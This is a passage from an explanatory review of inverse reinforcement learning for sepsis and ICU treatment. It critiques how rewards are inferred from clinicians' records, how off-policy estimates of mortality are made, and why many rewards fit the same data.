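Creatinine could also be a marker of how ill a patient is. In Bovenzi and colleagues' hypotension data, it averaged 2.07 mg/dL in the clusters with the lowest rewards and 1.42 mg/dL in those with the highest, although they used a different IRL method. Another possible explanation is the nearest-neighbour search. If it sends too many generated patients into states with high creatinine, the discriminator can use creatinine to identify them, and the reward for those states would fall regardless of what clinicians were aiming for.

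When the researchers ran the model several times, the combinations with the most extreme rewards stayed much the same, while the intermediate ones changed order. The puzzling creatinine penalties are among the intermediate ones, so there is little reason to read them as a clinical priority. The extreme rewards are more trustworthy, although every run used the same records and the same five measurements.

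A weak reward for a measurement is also poor evidence that clinicians ignore it. On a small survival dataset, Yang and colleagues' neural tree did not use the feature that an ordinary decision tree ranked as most important, yet it predicted slightly better than the ordinary tree (70.9% against 66.1%).

The intensivist said the review increased his confidence in choosing a reward for reinforcement learning. But he was one person judging one reward, and he had a reasonable explanation for most of the mismatches. Asking him to pick that reward out from plausible alternatives would have been a harder test.

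### Choosing the measurements in advance

Clinicians helped choose the five measurements, and a clinician then confirmed that the reward made sense. Some of this agreement came from the choice of measurements, because almost any reward that scores healthy values of them above unhealthy ones would look reasonable. The model could still have got the directions or the boundaries wrong. It could not represent an aim outside these five measurements.

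Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's introduction gives the example of an intensivist who might say that the goal of a vasopressor is to raise blood pressure, and forget to mention keeping the dose low to avoid harm. They present IRL as a way to uncover such unstated goals, but their reward contains no doses, so it can't include this one. The reward would also miss the aim of avoiding too much fluid, and any aim based on capillary refill time (how quickly colour returns to the skin after pressure), which SCCM suggests using to help guide treatment.

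Omitting an aim can also distort the rewards for the measurements that remain. If a clinician withholds fluid because the patient's lungs are filling up, a model without any measure of the lungs may underestimate how much the clinician cares about blood pressure or urine output.

Chang and colleagues criticise the limit of five measurements for reducing accuracy. Their reward uses 29 measurements, gives each its own curve and adds up the results, so a clinician can inspect one graph at a time. The reward is calculated from the patient's predicted state after treatment. It rises as MAP goes above 65 but falls once MAP passes 100, and it also falls when lactate exceeds 2. Their 74.7% action matching isn't directly comparable with 64.4%, because they used 16 treatments, two-hour windows and a different selection of patients. Unlike a table of combinations, separate curves can't show that low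 blood pressure is worse when urine output is also low.

The same experiment is a strong argument for making rewards readable. Chang and colleagues also fitted a reward with a straight line for each measurement, and its policy matched clinicians' actions about as often as the policy from the curves did. But the reward rose with lactate, and the policy prescribed only fluids, never vasopressors. Anyone who knows what lactate means could see the problem in the graph, although action matching did not reveal it.

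The copied policy predicted doses better than either of Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's inferred rewards. For studying clinicians' aims, giving up 6.7 points seems worthwhile, because the intensivist could question the boundary at 47 and the weight on creatinine, and could not have done so with the unrestricted network. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez sensibly suggest that clinicians use the reward as a starting point for defining their own. Repeating the analysis with other sets of measurements, such as one with the current vasopressor dose in place of creatinine, would help show how much the result depends on the measurements chosen originally.

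## Rewards as weights on severity scores, and judging them by estimated mortality

When an analyst chooses only the measurements in advance, the algorithm must still infer which values are good or bad. The analyst can also write out every term of the reward, so that the algorithm infers only the weight of each term. Chao Yu and several colleagues used this approach for ventilation, sedation and sepsis, borrowing many of the terms from rewards that other researchers had written by hand. For sepsis, they judged the inferred reward by estimating how many patients would die under a policy optimized for it.

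### Rewards written by hand

The simplest sepsis reward counts only survival. The AI Clinician's reward was +100 if a patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that survival is what matters to patients. They cite evidence that improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation in the short term can worsen survival later, and they say experienced clinicians often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good".

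The drawback is that a single number at the end has to account for every dose before it. As Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, point out, a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite good treatment. Raghu and colleagues had therefore added smaller rewards along the way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. For each four-hour step, their reward is

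r = −0.025 × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The function tanh leaves small changes almost as they are and keeps large ones between −1 and 1. At the end, the program gains 15 points if the patient survived intensive care and loses 15 if not.

Suppose a patient's SOFA score rises from 8 to 10 while lactate falls from 3.0 to 2.5. The SOFA term is −0.25 and the lactate term is +0.92, so the step's reward is about +0.67 even though the patient's organ failure has worsened. With these constants, one SOFA point counts as much as a lactate change of about 0.06 mmol/L, which is too small to show in a result reported to one decimal place. Raghu and colleagues tried several sets of constants and wanted to keep the step rewards small relative to the final 15 points. They give no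 clinical reason for the relative weights of SOFA and lactate.

*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a similar formula, but a one-point rise in SOFA costs 1 instead of 0.125, and survival is worth 25 points. One SOFA point then equals a lactate change of about 0.55 mmol/L, nearly nine times as much as before. (The printed lactate term subtracts the new lactate from itself, presumably a misprint.)

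Researchers still disagree about the right formula. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) reuse the 2017 constants and subtract 10 points for breaking a treatment guideline. Xu and colleagues leave survival out of the reward. They have a language model write code that scores the patient's condition, and their reward increases when that score improves and decreases with larger doses. They call the choice of weights in earlier rewards largely ad hoc.

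*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its sepsis reward from a smoothed SOFA score, and notes that the score depends partly on the vasopressor dose. Suppose a clinician starts norepinephrine at 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute for a patient with a MAP of 60. SOFA rises by 3 points even if the drug fully corrects the blood pressure, so the 2017 formula would lower the clinician's reward by 0.375 for treating the low pressure.

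### Inferring only the weights

*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) keeps formulas of this kind but infers the weights from clinicians' decisions. The study started with 8,860 admissions of ventilated adults in MIMIC-III and excluded those with less than 24 hours on the ventilator. Every ten minutes, the model chooses whether the patient is on the ventilator and which of four levels of a sedative to give. The reward has seven weights, which add up to 1 and cover stable vital signs, sudden changes in them, coming off the ventilator, staying off it, being off it with poor oxygenation, remaining on it and going back on it.

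Yu and colleagues first tried Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, but the policy never converged. They blamed the feature averages. A feature that adds up time on the ventilator grows with the length of the stay, which can depend on a shortage of beds as well as on the clinician's judgement. The averages therefore failed to separate expert decisions from others.

They switched to Bayesian IRL, the method that Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007. It starts with a prior, which says how plausible each reward is before anyone looks at the records, and updates it using

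P(R | records) ∝ P(R) × ∏ exp(αQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(αQ(s,b))

The product runs over the recorded decisions, and the sum runs over every treatment b that the clinician could have chosen. Q(s,a) is the highest expected total reward after giving treatment a in state s, if R were the true reward. α measures how reliably clinicians pick the better treatment. At α = 0 they choose at random, and at high values they almost never make a mistake.

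Suppose the two-state example has two candidate rewards. Both give 1 for adequate pressure, but the second also subtracts 1 for each dose increase. When pressure is low, raising the dose is better than holding it by 0.55 under the first reward and by 0.10 under the second. With α = 4, clinicians who pursue the first reward would raise the dose about 90% of the time, and those who pursue the second about 60% of the time. If the records show nine increases in ten decisions, the first reward is about ten times as likely as the second. With α = 1, it is only about four times as likely, so the analyst's assumption about how often clinicians make mistakes affects how strongly the records appear to favor the first reward.

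The method can only assign weights to the terms researchers give it. Yu and colleagues took their limits for safe vital signs and oxygenation from clinicians at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, while the decisions in the records come from Boston. They also excluded patients who were not successfully discharged, so the weights describe only the care of patients who were.

The relative sizes of the weights are also weak evidence for the main finding, that clinicians attend more to physiological stability than to oxygenation. The stability terms apply at every step, but the oxygenation term applies only when the patient is off the ventilator. A clinician who watches oxygen levels closely while the patient is still on the ventilator would therefore get no credit for it in this reward.

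### The mini-tree model for sepsis

Yu began studying sepsis in the same year, and later published a longer study with a different co-author, Huang, titled *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (2023). The study used records from 14,012 patients in MIMIC-III, of whom 14.5% died. Yu and Huang described each patient by 30 measurements, in hourly steps from admission to discharge, and kept the usual grid of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels.

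Their reward adds up changes from one hour to the next, with a weight for each:

R = Σ Wᵢ tanh(Sᵢ)

Four of the changes come from the Sepsis-3 definitions: those in SOFA, a shorter bedside version called quick SOFA (qSOFA), MAP and lactate. The other two come from a "mini-tree", a component that identifies the measurements most closely tied to death. It selected the partial pressure of oxygen in the blood and prothrombin time, which measures how long blood takes to clot. Yu and Huang then tried three pairs of changes, alone and in every combination, making seven reward forms. For each one, they trained a policy and estimated the share of patients who would die under it.

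| Changes that the reward counts | Estimated return | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| qSOFA, SOFA | −0.028 | 14.5% |
| MAP, lactate | −0.180 | 17.2% |
| Blood oxygen, prothrombin time | −0.025 | 14.7% |
| qSOFA, SOFA, MAP, lactate | 0.029 | 14.1% |
| qSOFA, SOFA, blood oxygen, prothrombin time | 0.037 | 13.9% |
| MAP, lactate, blood oxygen, prothrombin time | 0.231 | 11.3% |
| All six | 0.155 | 12.2% |
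| Clinicians' recorded treatment | −0.029 | 14.5% |

The stated margins of error are 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. Yu and Huang conclude that blood oxygen and prothrombin time can be important in treatment, because dropping them from the best reward raises estimated mortality by 5.9 points.

The article doesn't print the weights, which readers need to see what clinicians aim for. Its only supplement is a mathematical proof, and the code is available from the first author on request. The article defines the change in SOFA as the old score minus the new one, so an improvement is positive. For lactate and prothrombin time, it subtracts the old value from the new one, so these terms rise when the patient is usually getting worse. This would make sense if the weights on both terms were negative, or if the printed definitions were a mistake. Without the weights, a reader can't tell whether the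 reward favours falling or rising lactate.

If MAP is in ordinary units, the tanh function also gives small and large changes almost the same value. A rise of 3 mmHg counts as 0.995 and a rise of 30 mmHg counts as 1, so the reward would record little more than whether the pressure went up or down. Lactate is a problem because laboratories measure it much less often than hourly. Yu and Huang filled the gaps with a regression model, so many of the hourly changes must come from that model.

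It is also doubtful that the reward describes clinicians' aims at all. The mini-tree uses its two measurements because they help predict death, whether or not clinicians were trying to change them. Fluids and vasopressors, for example, do not treat slow clotting. Yu and Huang cite the falling training loss as evidence that the method finds good weights, but the loss they print measures how consistent the network's value estimates are with one another. If every weight were zero, all the values would be zero, and so would the loss.

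A more relevant check would be whether the policy that maximises the reward treats patients as clinicians did. Yu and Huang don't report how often the two chose the same action, but their other results suggest a poor match. The learned policies generally give 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than clinicians did. Yu and Huang also say that clinicians' most common choice was a high dose of both, which is surprising because most patients in the AI Clinician's cohort received no vasopressor. Either the cohorts are very different or something went wrong in coding the doses.

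### Estimating how a new policy would perform

No patient ever received treatment under Yu and Huang's policies, so the mortality figures come from off-policy evaluation. This means using records of one policy, here the clinicians', to estimate how another would have performed. One common method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to resemble what the new policy would have done. Patient i gets the weight

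ρᵢ = ∏ π_new(a|s) / π_clinician(a|s)

where the product runs over all the patient's treatment decisions. Suppose a patient received three treatments that the new policy would have chosen with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, and clinicians with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The weight is 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. The usual version, weighted importance sampling, then takes a weighted average of the patients' total rewards:

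V = Σ ρᵢGᵢ / Σ ρᵢ

where Gᵢ is patient i's total reward.

If the new policy always gives one particular dose in each state, a single disagreement reduces a patient's weight to zero. With a 50% chance of agreement in each of 13 four-hour windows, only about 2 out of 17,000 patients would match in every window. Hourly steps require more matches, so even with 90% agreement per hour, only about 18 of the roughly 2,800 patients in a test set the size of Yu and Huang's would match for all 48 hours.

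The effective sample size shows how much information is left:

ESS = (Σρᵢ)² / Σρᵢ²

If 99 patients have a weight of 0.1 and one has a weight of 10, the effective sample size is about 4, because that one patient largely determines the estimate. As expected, Sun and Tang found larger effective sample sizes with longer steps, reaching over 350 with eight-hour steps but at most about 80 with one-hour steps on their validation data. Shorter steps mean more decisions per patient, and so more chances for the treatment to depart from the policy.

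The patients who do match are also unusual in that they tend to have very short stays in intensive care, as Gottesman and colleagues found in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). Jeter and colleagues showed in 2019 how misleading this can be. They evaluated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, and it scored better than the clinicians in most of their repeated estimates.

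Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for this policy uses only patients who received neither treatment, and those are the healthiest. That is correct, and it explains the result. They also argued that the AI Clinician doesn't benefit from the same bias, because a biased program would have recommended no treatment, while theirs recommended more vasopressors than clinicians gave. This is less convincing, because they computed the AI Clinician's policy from a transition model and used importance sampling to evaluate it, so a bias in the evaluation would not necessarily affect the recommended doses. Its score could still depend on a different unusual group of patients.

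In the same reply, they report that 2.5 million simulated trajectories from their transition model had a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records. This is a good check on the model, but because the simulated patients received the clinicians' treatment, it doesn't show that the model would predict mortality correctly for treatments that clinicians rarely gave. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which also tests sepsis policies in a simulator, concludes that neither simulation nor importance sampling is enough alone, and that agreement between them is stronger evidence than either.

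### Doubly robust estimates

Yu and Huang used a doubly robust estimator for their table. It starts from a model's prediction of how well the patient will do and corrects it with the patient's actual results:

V_DR(s) = V̂(s) + ρ(r + γV_DR(s′) − Q̂(s,a))

Here ρ is the ratio of probabilities at one step, V̂ is the predicted value of the policy from state s, and Q̂ is the predicted value of the treatment that the patient received. Suppose V̂ and Q̂ are both 5, ρ is 2, and the reward plus the discounted estimate from the next state is 4. The record then lowers the estimate from 5 to 5 + 2 × (4 − 5) = 3. If the policy would never have chosen the treatment that the patient received, ρ is 0 and the estimate stays at 5, whatever happened to the patient.

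The correction therefore has no effect when the new policy differs from clinicians' decisions. Raghu and colleagues recognised this in 2017 and warned that their value estimates might be unreliable. Yu and Huang trained their policies with the same type of network, which normally picks a single best dose. If the policies they evaluated picked doses this way, the claimed benefit of giving 40% less fluid depends mostly on the model's predictions.

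They also propose a new estimator and show that its results vary less than those of the alternatives. Low variation is useful only if the estimates are close to the truth, and in their analysis the bound on the new estimator's bias grows with trajectory length.

### Turning a return into a death rate

When a reward counts only survival, the average return can be converted to mortality with simple arithmetic. With +100 for survival, −100 for death and no discounting, an average return of 71 means that 14.5% of patients died. A return based on changes in blood pressure and clotting time can't be converted this way, so Yu and Huang used the records to build a conversion.

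They grouped patients' states into 300 clusters and estimated the value of each recorded treatment under the clinicians' policy. They then labeled each step by whether the patient eventually died, sorted the steps by value, and calculated the death rate at each level. On the resulting curve, the death rate falls as the value rises. To estimate mortality under a new policy, they used the curve to find the death rate at that policy's return.

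The curve compares different patients under the same clinicians, and those with high values may have been less ill. A death rate of 11.3% among patients with a value of 0.23 doesn't mean that sicker patients would reach that rate if different doses raised their estimated return to 0.23. The margins of error in the table don't cover this uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the conversion from return to mortality were correct.

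Clinicians' decisions to stop treatment can also distort the link between doses and deaths. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) notes that clinicians often withdraw vasopressors when a patient moves to comfort care, and that the records do not label this. In the studies it cites, the share of patients dying in intensive care who had life-sustaining treatment withdrawn ranged from 0% to 84%. A low dose may precede death because the clinicians no longer expected the patient to survive.

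### Scoring a policy by its own reward

A policy that maximises a reward will usually score higher than clinicians on that same reward, but the higher score may not mean better results for patients. In the two-state example, suppose the reward is 1 for every dose increase. A policy that raises the dose at every review scores 10, while the clinicians, who raise it only when pressure is low, score 1.2. Yet the policy keeps patients' pressure adequate exactly as often as the clinicians do.

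Yu and Huang don't say which reward they used for the mortality curve or for the returns in the table. If they scored each policy by its own reward, the returns are on different scales, and a single curve can't convert all of them to mortality. For example, doubling every weight would double the return without changing any dose. The table would also need seven returns for the clinicians, one for each reward, but it gives only one. If Yu and Huang scored everything by the same reward, the policy trained on that reward had an advantage over the others.

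Xu and colleagues partly avoid circularity by scoring all their policies with a separate reward, written by a language model that had no part in the training. On sepsis, clinicians score −54.5 and the best policy scores −12.4, which they report as a 77.3% improvement. But nobody has shown that a higher score on this reward means healthier patients. The percentage is also arbitrary, because adding 60 points to every patient's total would turn the same difference into an improvement of more than 700%.

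### How fragile the estimates are

Recent results give good reason to distrust small differences in estimated value, and perhaps large ones. Wu and colleagues tested seven general-purpose language models on 725 MIMIC-IV patients, without special training or access to a simulator. All seven scored above the clinicians on both weighted importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator. One small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, followed the sepsis guidelines in only 78% of its decisions, compared with 95% for clinicians, and recommended extreme overdoses about eleven times as often as they did. If nearly every policy scores above the clinicians, including one like this, these estimators are of little use for distinguishing good policies from bad ones.

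The ranking of the policies also depends on the estimator. The AI Clinician scores higher than the 2017 deep Q-network under weighted importance sampling (9.9 to 6.2) but lower under the doubly robust estimator (6.0 to 8.7). Wu and colleagues also use a third method, which applies the weights step by step. It gives the clinicians' own treatment a value of 10.8, while weighted importance sampling gives 5.3 for the same patients. The printed formula could explain this gap, because it divides the rewards at each step by the number of patients still in the data. Suppose half the patients leave after one step and half after two, and each earns 15 on leaving. The true average is 15, but the formula gives 7.5 for the first step and 15 for the second, for a total of 22.5.

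A larger dataset doesn't necessarily help. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated a policy for preventing blood clots after a stroke on 44,894 patients. The effective sample size was 94, or 0.2% of the total, against a recommended minimum of 10%. Two ways of estimating the policy's value differed by 0.055 under the standard reward, which exceeded the study's limit of 0.02. They differed by 0.007, within the limit, under a reward adjusted for differences between patients who received different treatments.

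Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, treats agreement among estimators as a useful diagnostic but warns that they share assumptions, for instance that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The estimates can therefore agree and still be wrong. If clinicians gave less fluid to patients who looked better in ways that nobody charted, every method could wrongly attribute those patients' better outcomes to the lower dose.

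Zhao arranges the evidence for a treatment program in six steps: establishing that the decision problem makes clinical sense, establishing that the records can support the comparison, estimating the policy's value, testing how well the estimate holds up under other assumptions, running studies with real patients, and monitoring the program in routine use. Yu and Huang's mortality figures belong to the third step, where Zhao asks for several estimators, effective sample sizes and simple baselines. Their table uses one estimator and gives no effective sample size. A policy of giving no treatment would have been an informative baseline, given what Jeter and colleagues found.

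Zhao also argues that any such study should report sensitivity to the reward as a main result. If small changes to the reward produce very different policies, the researchers have found a problem with how they specified the goal, and they shouldn't just pick the policy that scores best. Yu and Huang's results fit this description. The reward based on MAP and lactate gives the worst mortality in the table, but adding two measurements that don't help by themselves gives the best. This seems more likely to reflect an unstable estimate than a real interaction among the four measurements. *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, found similar instability in more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data, where random policies beat trained ones under some rewards and evaluation methods.

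### Good for patients, or what clinicians want

If the estimates are accurate and a policy trained on the best reward would cut mortality from 14.5% to 11.3%, that is an excellent reason to pursue the reward, but it does not show that clinicians already do. The policy can only lower mortality by treating patients differently than clinicians did. Anyone who claims that the reward describes clinicians' aims would have to explain why clinicians pursue those aims so badly, and why they tend to give too much of both treatments.

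Yu and Huang say they infer "the reward functions of clinicians", but they select among the seven rewards by estimated mortality, which can favor a less accurate reward. If clinicians cared a great deal about lowering lactate and gave extra fluid to do it, an accurate reward would give lactate a large weight. A program that pursued this reward more consistently than the clinicians would give even more fluid. If the extra fluid harmed some patients, the program's estimated mortality would be higher than the clinicians', and choosing the reward with the lowest estimated mortality would reject the accurate one.

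## Why many different rewards fit the same treatment records

Many different rewards can explain clinicians' choices perfectly, even if an analyst knows exactly how often clinicians choose each treatment in each state and exactly what each treatment does to patients. A good fit to the recorded treatments therefore can't establish which reward clinicians follow, and neither can estimated mortality. Whether the data and the assumptions determine a single reward is called the problem of identifiability.

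### Constants and scales

A reward that gives the same number to every state and treatment makes all treatments equally good, so any behaviour is optimal under it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) calls this a pathological case, but less extreme changes to a reward can also be impossible to detect from the records. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward adds 10 to the value of every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This assumes that the rewards continue forever. In intensive-care data, a trajectory ends at death or discharge, so an extra 1 per time window favours treatments that keep the patient in the data for longer.

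Doubling every reward doesn't change which treatment is best. In the maximum causal entropy model, it makes clinicians choose that treatment more consistently, for example 7.4 times as often as another instead of 2.7 times. But the analyst has no separate measure of how carefully clinicians pursue rewards. Larger rewards pursued less carefully can produce the same records, so the size of an inferred reward means little by itself.

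### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a much larger family of changes that leave the best policy alone. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof takes a few lines. Along a trajectory, the discounted sum of the added terms is

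[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Every later term cancels the same way except the last, which the discount shrinks toward zero. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the patient's starting state and not on any treatment, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

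The new reward can look very different from the old one. Suppose the old reward is 1 for each review that finds the pressure adequate, and Φ is 10 for adequate pressure and 0 for low pressure. With γ = 0.9, the new reward is 9 when a patient recovers (0 + 9 − 0), 0 when a patient stays well (1 + 9 − 10), and −9 when a patient relapses (1 + 0 − 10). A reader would conclude that clinicians care about the moment of recovery and not about keeping the pressure up afterwards, even though the same treatments are best for every patient under both rewards.

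Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from rescaling, no other change is safe in every environment. More changes are safe if the analyst knows the environment. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) adds changes that keep each treatment's average reward the same. Suppose a treatment works 80% of the time. Adding 1 to the reward when it works and subtracting 4 when it fails changes the average by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. The records therefore can't show whether a clinician was trying to achieve the good result or avoid the bad one. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of these changes, shaping and rescaling can turn one into the other.

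### A reward for every value function

Shaping starts from a reward and finds others like it. Cao and colleagues start from the clinicians' policy π and describe every reward that explains it, assuming that clinicians follow the maximum causal entropy model. Pick any function V that gives a number to each state. Then the reward

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

explains π exactly, where the average is over the next states that treatment a could lead to. To check this, calculate the Q of each treatment:

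Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] = log π(a|s) + V(s)

The treatment probabilities sum to 1, so the sum of exp(Q(s,a)) over treatments is exp(V(s)). The logarithm of that sum is V(s), as the model requires. The predicted probability of treatment a is exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), which equals π(a|s).

Since V was arbitrary, we can't infer from the policy how good it is to be in a state. Cao and colleagues also explain this by counting. With 713 clusters of patients and 25 treatments, as in Choudhary and colleagues' benchmark, a full reward table has 17,825 entries. The treatment probabilities in each cluster add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 24 independent numbers per cluster, or 17,112. The remaining 713 numbers are the values of V, and records from more patients wouldn't help to find them.

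Setting V to zero everywhere gives r(s,a) = log π(a|s), the logarithm of the clinicians' policy. This reward fits the records as well as any reward can, so a perfect fit is not evidence that an algorithm has found a goal. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez found that their most extreme rewards were similar on every run. That similarity is not enough evidence either, because an algorithm may consistently return similar rewards even when different ones fit equally well.

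### Survival or normal blood pressure

Adding death to the earlier example shows why the choice matters. A patient is now hypotensive, stable or dead. Clinicians decide only whether to raise a hypotensive patient's vasopressor dose, and stable patients stay stable. One candidate reward, for normal blood pressure, gives 1 at each review where the patient is stable. The other, for survival, gives 1 at each review where the patient is alive. With γ = 0.9, the stable state has a value of 10 under both rewards.

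The last two columns of the table give the value of treating a hypotensive patient the same way at every review. Under the survival reward, for example, the value V of raising the dose of the usual drug satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.18 × V), so V is about 9.8.

| Treatment | Stable next | Still hypotensive | Dead | Value for normal pressure | Value for survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
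| Hold the dose | 30% | 65% | 5% | 6.5 | 8.9 |
| Raise the dose, usual drug | 80% | 18% | 2% | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Raise the dose, more toxic drug | 80% | 5% | 15% | 7.5 | 8.6 |

With the usual drug, both rewards favour raising the dose, so a clinician who cares only about survival and one who cares only about blood pressure would make the same choice for each patient. If the hospital switches to a drug that raises the pressure just as often but kills more patients, the pressure reward still favours raising the dose (7.5, against 6.5 for holding it), but the survival reward now favours holding it (8.9, against 8.6 for raising it).

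The two rewards can also make the same predictions when clinicians are inconsistent. Under the maximum causal entropy model, the pressure reward predicts that clinicians raise the dose of the usual drug 66% of the time. The survival reward predicts the same rate if the analyst multiplies the reward by 2.4, which is allowed because its scale is unknown. A third reward, with V set to zero, assigns log 0.66 to raising the dose and log 0.34 to holding it, so it predicts 66% by construction.

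For the more toxic drug, the three predictions are 51%, 25% and 66%. The third is unchanged because a reward that restates the policy predicts the same behaviour whatever the drug does. Such a reward is therefore no better than a copied policy at predicting behaviour with the new drug.

### What would narrow the choice

An analyst can rule out some of these rewards by letting the reward depend only on the patient's state. If a and b are two treatments, the formula above then gives

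log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ{E[V(s′)|s,a] − E[V(s′)|s,b]}

When clinicians can prefer one treatment over another only because it tends to lead to better states, their preferences carry information about V, the value of each state. Cao and colleagues prove that these preferences identify the reward, up to a constant, if the treatments differ enough in where they lead. This condition holds if any function of the state that has the same expected next value under all treatments, in every state, must be constant. They add that Fu and colleagues' similar condition for adversarial IRL is not precise about which treatments must be available.

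Restricting the reward to depend only on the state isn't enough to identify it in the example, because the pressure reward and the survival reward both meet that restriction. The example has only one real decision, which gives one equation for three unknown values. Sepsis data can in principle narrow the reward further, since 25 treatments give up to 24 comparisons in each state, but clinicians rarely use most of those treatments in any given state. A state-only reward also can't include an aim such as keeping the dose low, and for many policies no state-only reward fits exactly.

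Another approach is to observe behavior under the same reward in two settings. Cao and colleagues show that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different transition models, usually determine the reward up to a constant. A hospital that had used both drugs in the table would therefore be informative. Intensive-care databases offer few such comparisons. MIMIC covers one hospital. Other databases cover several, but norepinephrine presumably acts in much the same way at each hospital, and an apparent difference in its effects could come from a different mix of patients. The analyst would also have to assume that clinicians everywhere have the same aims. The analyst usually picks the discount factor, and nobody has records from two groups of clinicians whose discount factors are known. Even when two settings are enough in theory to identify the reward, Cao and colleagues warn that small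 errors in the estimated policies and transitions can make the recovered reward unstable if the settings are too similar.

Changes in behaviour near the end of a task can also reveal the reward, if the task lasts a known, fixed number of steps and the analyst knows what the final state is worth. However, clinicians don't know in advance when an intensive-care stay will end, and most sepsis models estimate one policy for all time windows.

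The remaining option is to fix the reward of one reference treatment in each state. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, who lists physicians' treatment decisions among the uses of these methods, traces the idea to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002). If r(s,a₀) is known for the reference treatment a₀, then

V(s) = r(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s′)|s,a₀]

These linear equations have one solution, which gives V, and V determines every other reward. Setting the reward to 0 for giving no fluid and no vasopressor, which seems like a natural reference, assumes that leaving a patient in shock untreated is as good, for that window, as leaving a healthy patient untreated.

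In the example, suppose an analyst sets the reward to 0 for holding a hypotensive patient's dose and for the patient being stable or dead. The inferred reward is then about 1.75 for raising the dose and 0 for recovery. If the analyst instead sets the reward for being stable to 1, the reward inferred from the same records is the one for normal blood pressure. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model* (2025) acknowledges that the best policy is the same whichever reference the analyst picks. The records therefore can't show whether the reference was right.

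Because many rewards can fit the same records, some recent work chooses one by a fixed rule, which makes the results reproducible. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to choose the reward and bounds the error in estimating it. The bound does not cover the difference between the chosen reward and what clinicians care about, which may be large.

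### Whether treatments change the predicted course

A state-only reward is the easiest of these restrictions to apply to sepsis data, but it works only if treatments visibly change what happens next. Suppose clinicians raise the dose for 88% of hypotensive patients, so that the log-odds are 2, and that every patient is either stable or hypotensive at the next review. If raising the dose adds 50 percentage points to the chance of being stable, and the discount factor is 0.9, the difference in value between the two states must be 2 / (0.9 × 0.5), or about 4.4. If it adds only 2 points, the difference must be 111, and if it adds 1 point, 222. A transition model that underestimates a 2-point effect by one point therefore doubles the answer. If raising the dose adds nothing, no state-only reward can explain the clinicians' preference.

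Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, tested how much treatments help to predict the course of sepsis. They used hourly data on 33,779 patients from MIMIC-IV and the multi-hospital database eICU. They trained 81 neural networks to predict changes over 6, 12 or 18 hours in three measures of severity: the SOFA score, the SIRS score for signs of inflammation, and the shock index. Some networks received both the patient's state and the upcoming doses of fluid and vasopressor, some only the state, and some only the doses.

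Knowing the doses made almost no difference to the predictions. The researchers also gave the trained networks false doses, either all zero or shuffled at random. The typical error differed from the error with the true doses by at most 0.05 standard deviations for two of the measures and 0.1 for SOFA. Only replacing every dose with the average made the predictions clearly worse, probably because few patients receive both treatments at every step.

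Park and colleagues tried to predict the doses from the patient's state, and the predictions were poor, especially for fluids and for doses several hours ahead. So clinicians do vary their treatment of patients in the same state, and uniform treatment does not explain why the doses add no information beyond the state. The variation seems to have little measurable effect on severity. The researchers suggest that a range of doses may work about equally well for a given patient.

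This result is a problem for a state-only reward, which can explain clinicians' preferences only by differences in what happens next. But it doesn't prove that those differences are absent. The researchers say that their networks may have failed to use the doses well, and that filling in missing data may have made patients look more alike. A vasopressor can also restore blood pressure within minutes without changing a severity score six hours later. And sicker patients tend to get more of the drug, which can hide its benefit. This last explanation would still leave IRL with a problem, because the algorithm would learn from a transition model in which the drug has no effect.

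### When the assumed link between reward and behaviour is wrong

So far, the analyst has known how clinicians turn a reward into decisions. In practice this is an assumption, and Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in it are harmless. They compared three common models of behaviour:

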